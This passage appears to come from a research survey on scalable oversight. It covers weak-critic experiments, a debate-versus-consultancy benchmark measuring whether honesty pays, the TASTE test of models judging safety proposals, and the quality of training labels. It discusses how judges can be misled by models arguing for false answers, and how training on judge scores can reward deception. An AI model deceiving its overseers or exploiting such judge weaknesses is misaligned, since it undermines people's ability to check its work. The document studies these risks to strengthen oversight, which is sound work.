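On the science questions, misleading critiques were worse than no critique. On IFEval, scores rose by 9 points even with harmful critiques, which suggests that much of the benefit came from having a second attempt. The comparison has no run in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique, so it doesn't show how much the critic's advice contributed.

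A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen critic raised an 8-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy on 60 competition mathematics problems from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two correct answers. The critic solved only 40% of the problems on its own.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as if it had seen a useful critique, without being shown one. They report that the model improved over successive rounds. But they kept a critique only if the revised answer was correct. That filter needs an answer key or another reliable check, which is often missing when people cannot check the work. The result is therefore better evidence that weak critics can help a strong model than that they can oversee it on their own.

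### Measuring whether honesty pays

The accuracy of a judge's labels can be misleading as a measure of oversight. A judge that believes everything an honest model says will be highly accurate, but it will believe a dishonest model just as readily. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, proposed measuring how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. For a question with one true and one false answer, their agent score difference is

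$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the judge's belief in the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is its belief in the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two need not add up to 1 because they come from separate runs. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. A judge that fully believes whichever answer is argued for gets a difference of zero.

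This measure is more relevant to training than accuracy because it corresponds to the margin between an honest and a dishonest answer. Rewarding a policy with the judge's belief encourages honesty only if that margin is positive.

For their experiment, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a squared-error version of the score. Their formula simplifies to $2(p_{\text{true}} - p_{\text{false}})$, so half of each published score is the average gap in belief:

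| Protocol | Average gap in belief |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 0.62 |
| Judge reads one argument | 0.61 |
| Judge questions a consultant, four versions | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate did best, while questioning a consultant made the judge much easier to mislead. More persuasive models tended to widen the gap in debate, which is encouraging for work with stronger systems. But the experiment used only 100 school mathematics problems and one judge, GPT-4o mini. The researchers also told the models to argue for false answers, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might argue differently.

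An average can also hide cases where dishonesty scores higher than honesty. If the gap is 0.8 on 90 questions and −0.3 on the other ten, the average is 0.69, about the same as for debate. Training a policy on those scores would still reward arguing for the false answer on the ten questions. For this reason, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst cases.

### Judging research proposals

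The value of a research proposal is much harder to establish than the correctness of work in programming or school mathematics, where problems have known answers. An AI system that automated safety research would have to judge many proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, and four of them read each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

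The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's interval extends roughly 10 points either way, so the test cannot rank models reliably. Still, there is no sign in the results that general progress in AI has improved judgement of these proposals.

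Fable 5 was 69% accurate on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, compared with 60% overall. If both figures come from the same runs, it got only about 4 of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time.

The likely reason is that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Their written justifications suggest that the prompt drove 42% of predictions on same-prompt pairs and 5% on other pairs. Hiding the prompt raised their accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 points. Best-of-N selection and group-based training compare answers to the same prompt, so Fable 5's overall accuracy probably overstates its usefulness for both.

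The proposals may also have made the test unusually hard. Opus 4.6 helped filter them through several rounds of best-of-N selection, which may have removed many of the differences an AI judge could see. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search. Fable 5 did score higher with more effort, up from 48% at its lowest effort setting.

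Models do better when experiments give them feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems and measured how well they designed a series of experiments and drew conclusions from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model running experiments can find out that an idea was wrong and change course, which it cannot do when choosing between proposals.

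### Training on scientists' ratings

Specialised training can improve an evaluator's judgement of research ideas. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that an AI had generated from their own recent papers, and 6,749 of them returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The researchers converted each scientist's ratings into pairs and used them to train a 14-billion-parameter scoring model, using the Bradley-Terry loss with a margin that grew with the gap between the ratings. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs.

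| Scoring model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general scoring model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |

Bao and colleagues compare these results with peer review, where two reviewers agreed on the better of two conference submissions 61% of the time. The comparison is loose because the scoring models predicted how one scientist rated ideas related to their own paper, while the peer-review figure measures agreement between reviewers of finished submissions.

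Scientists also systematically rated ideas that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel, and were more willing to adopt them. A scoring model trained on these ratings will probably favour familiar ideas too. Adding ratings from thousands more scientists with the same preference would not correct this. Scientific Judge avoids the cost of expert ratings by learning from citation counts, but citation counts are also biased.

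### More labels or better labels

If label errors are independent, raising the accuracy of each label from 60% to 80% cuts the number needed for a 95% reliable majority vote from about 65 to seven. A developer could pay about nine times as much for each of the better labels without spending more overall. If the labels share a bias, better labels can be worth even more, because even an unlimited number of cheaper labels may not be enough.

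Baig and colleagues' data show how hard it is to improve quality. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same prompt matched the preferences of researchers from another discussion pair.

| Preferences included | Agreement | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
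| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, gap of at least two points | 83% | 19 |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when the researcher was strongly confident, and with so few comparisons, the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance. The discussions added an hour to every 90 minutes of individual work. Keeping only comparisons with wide gaps gave the highest agreement, but it left very few comparisons and removed the close calls, so part of the improvement came from making the task easier.

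The same dataset supports both sides of the argument over dense and sparse labels. The case for dense labels is that they get more from scarce expert time. The researchers scored all proposals on one scale, so Baig and colleagues could also compare proposals for different prompts. This added 147 comparisons with wide score gaps to the 19 between proposals for the same prompt, with no extra reading. Agreement on the added comparisons was 79%, nearly as high as on the same-prompt ones.

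The case for sparse, carefully checked labels is that they limit the damage from any one mistake. Before Baig and colleagues capped each proposal at ten pairs, one proposal was in 40 of the test's 166 pairs. If the researchers had misjudged it, up to a quarter of the labels could have been wrong. The cap reduced that risk but removed 74 pairs.

No study appears to have compared pairwise, listwise and top-choice losses on labels from a weak or biased overseer. Programming problems with hidden tests would suit such a study, because researchers could train an evaluator with each loss on a weak judge's labels, then use the tests to measure the errors each evaluator learned from the judge.

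Without that evidence, a sensible approach is to collect full orders or ratings when experts have to read all the answers anyway, and to limit how many training pairs each answer appears in. The developer should also reserve some expert time for a small test set, checked by people who did not supply the training labels. That set should include confident but wrong answers and answers designed to expose suspected biases, because a random sample may contain too few of them to reveal the problem.
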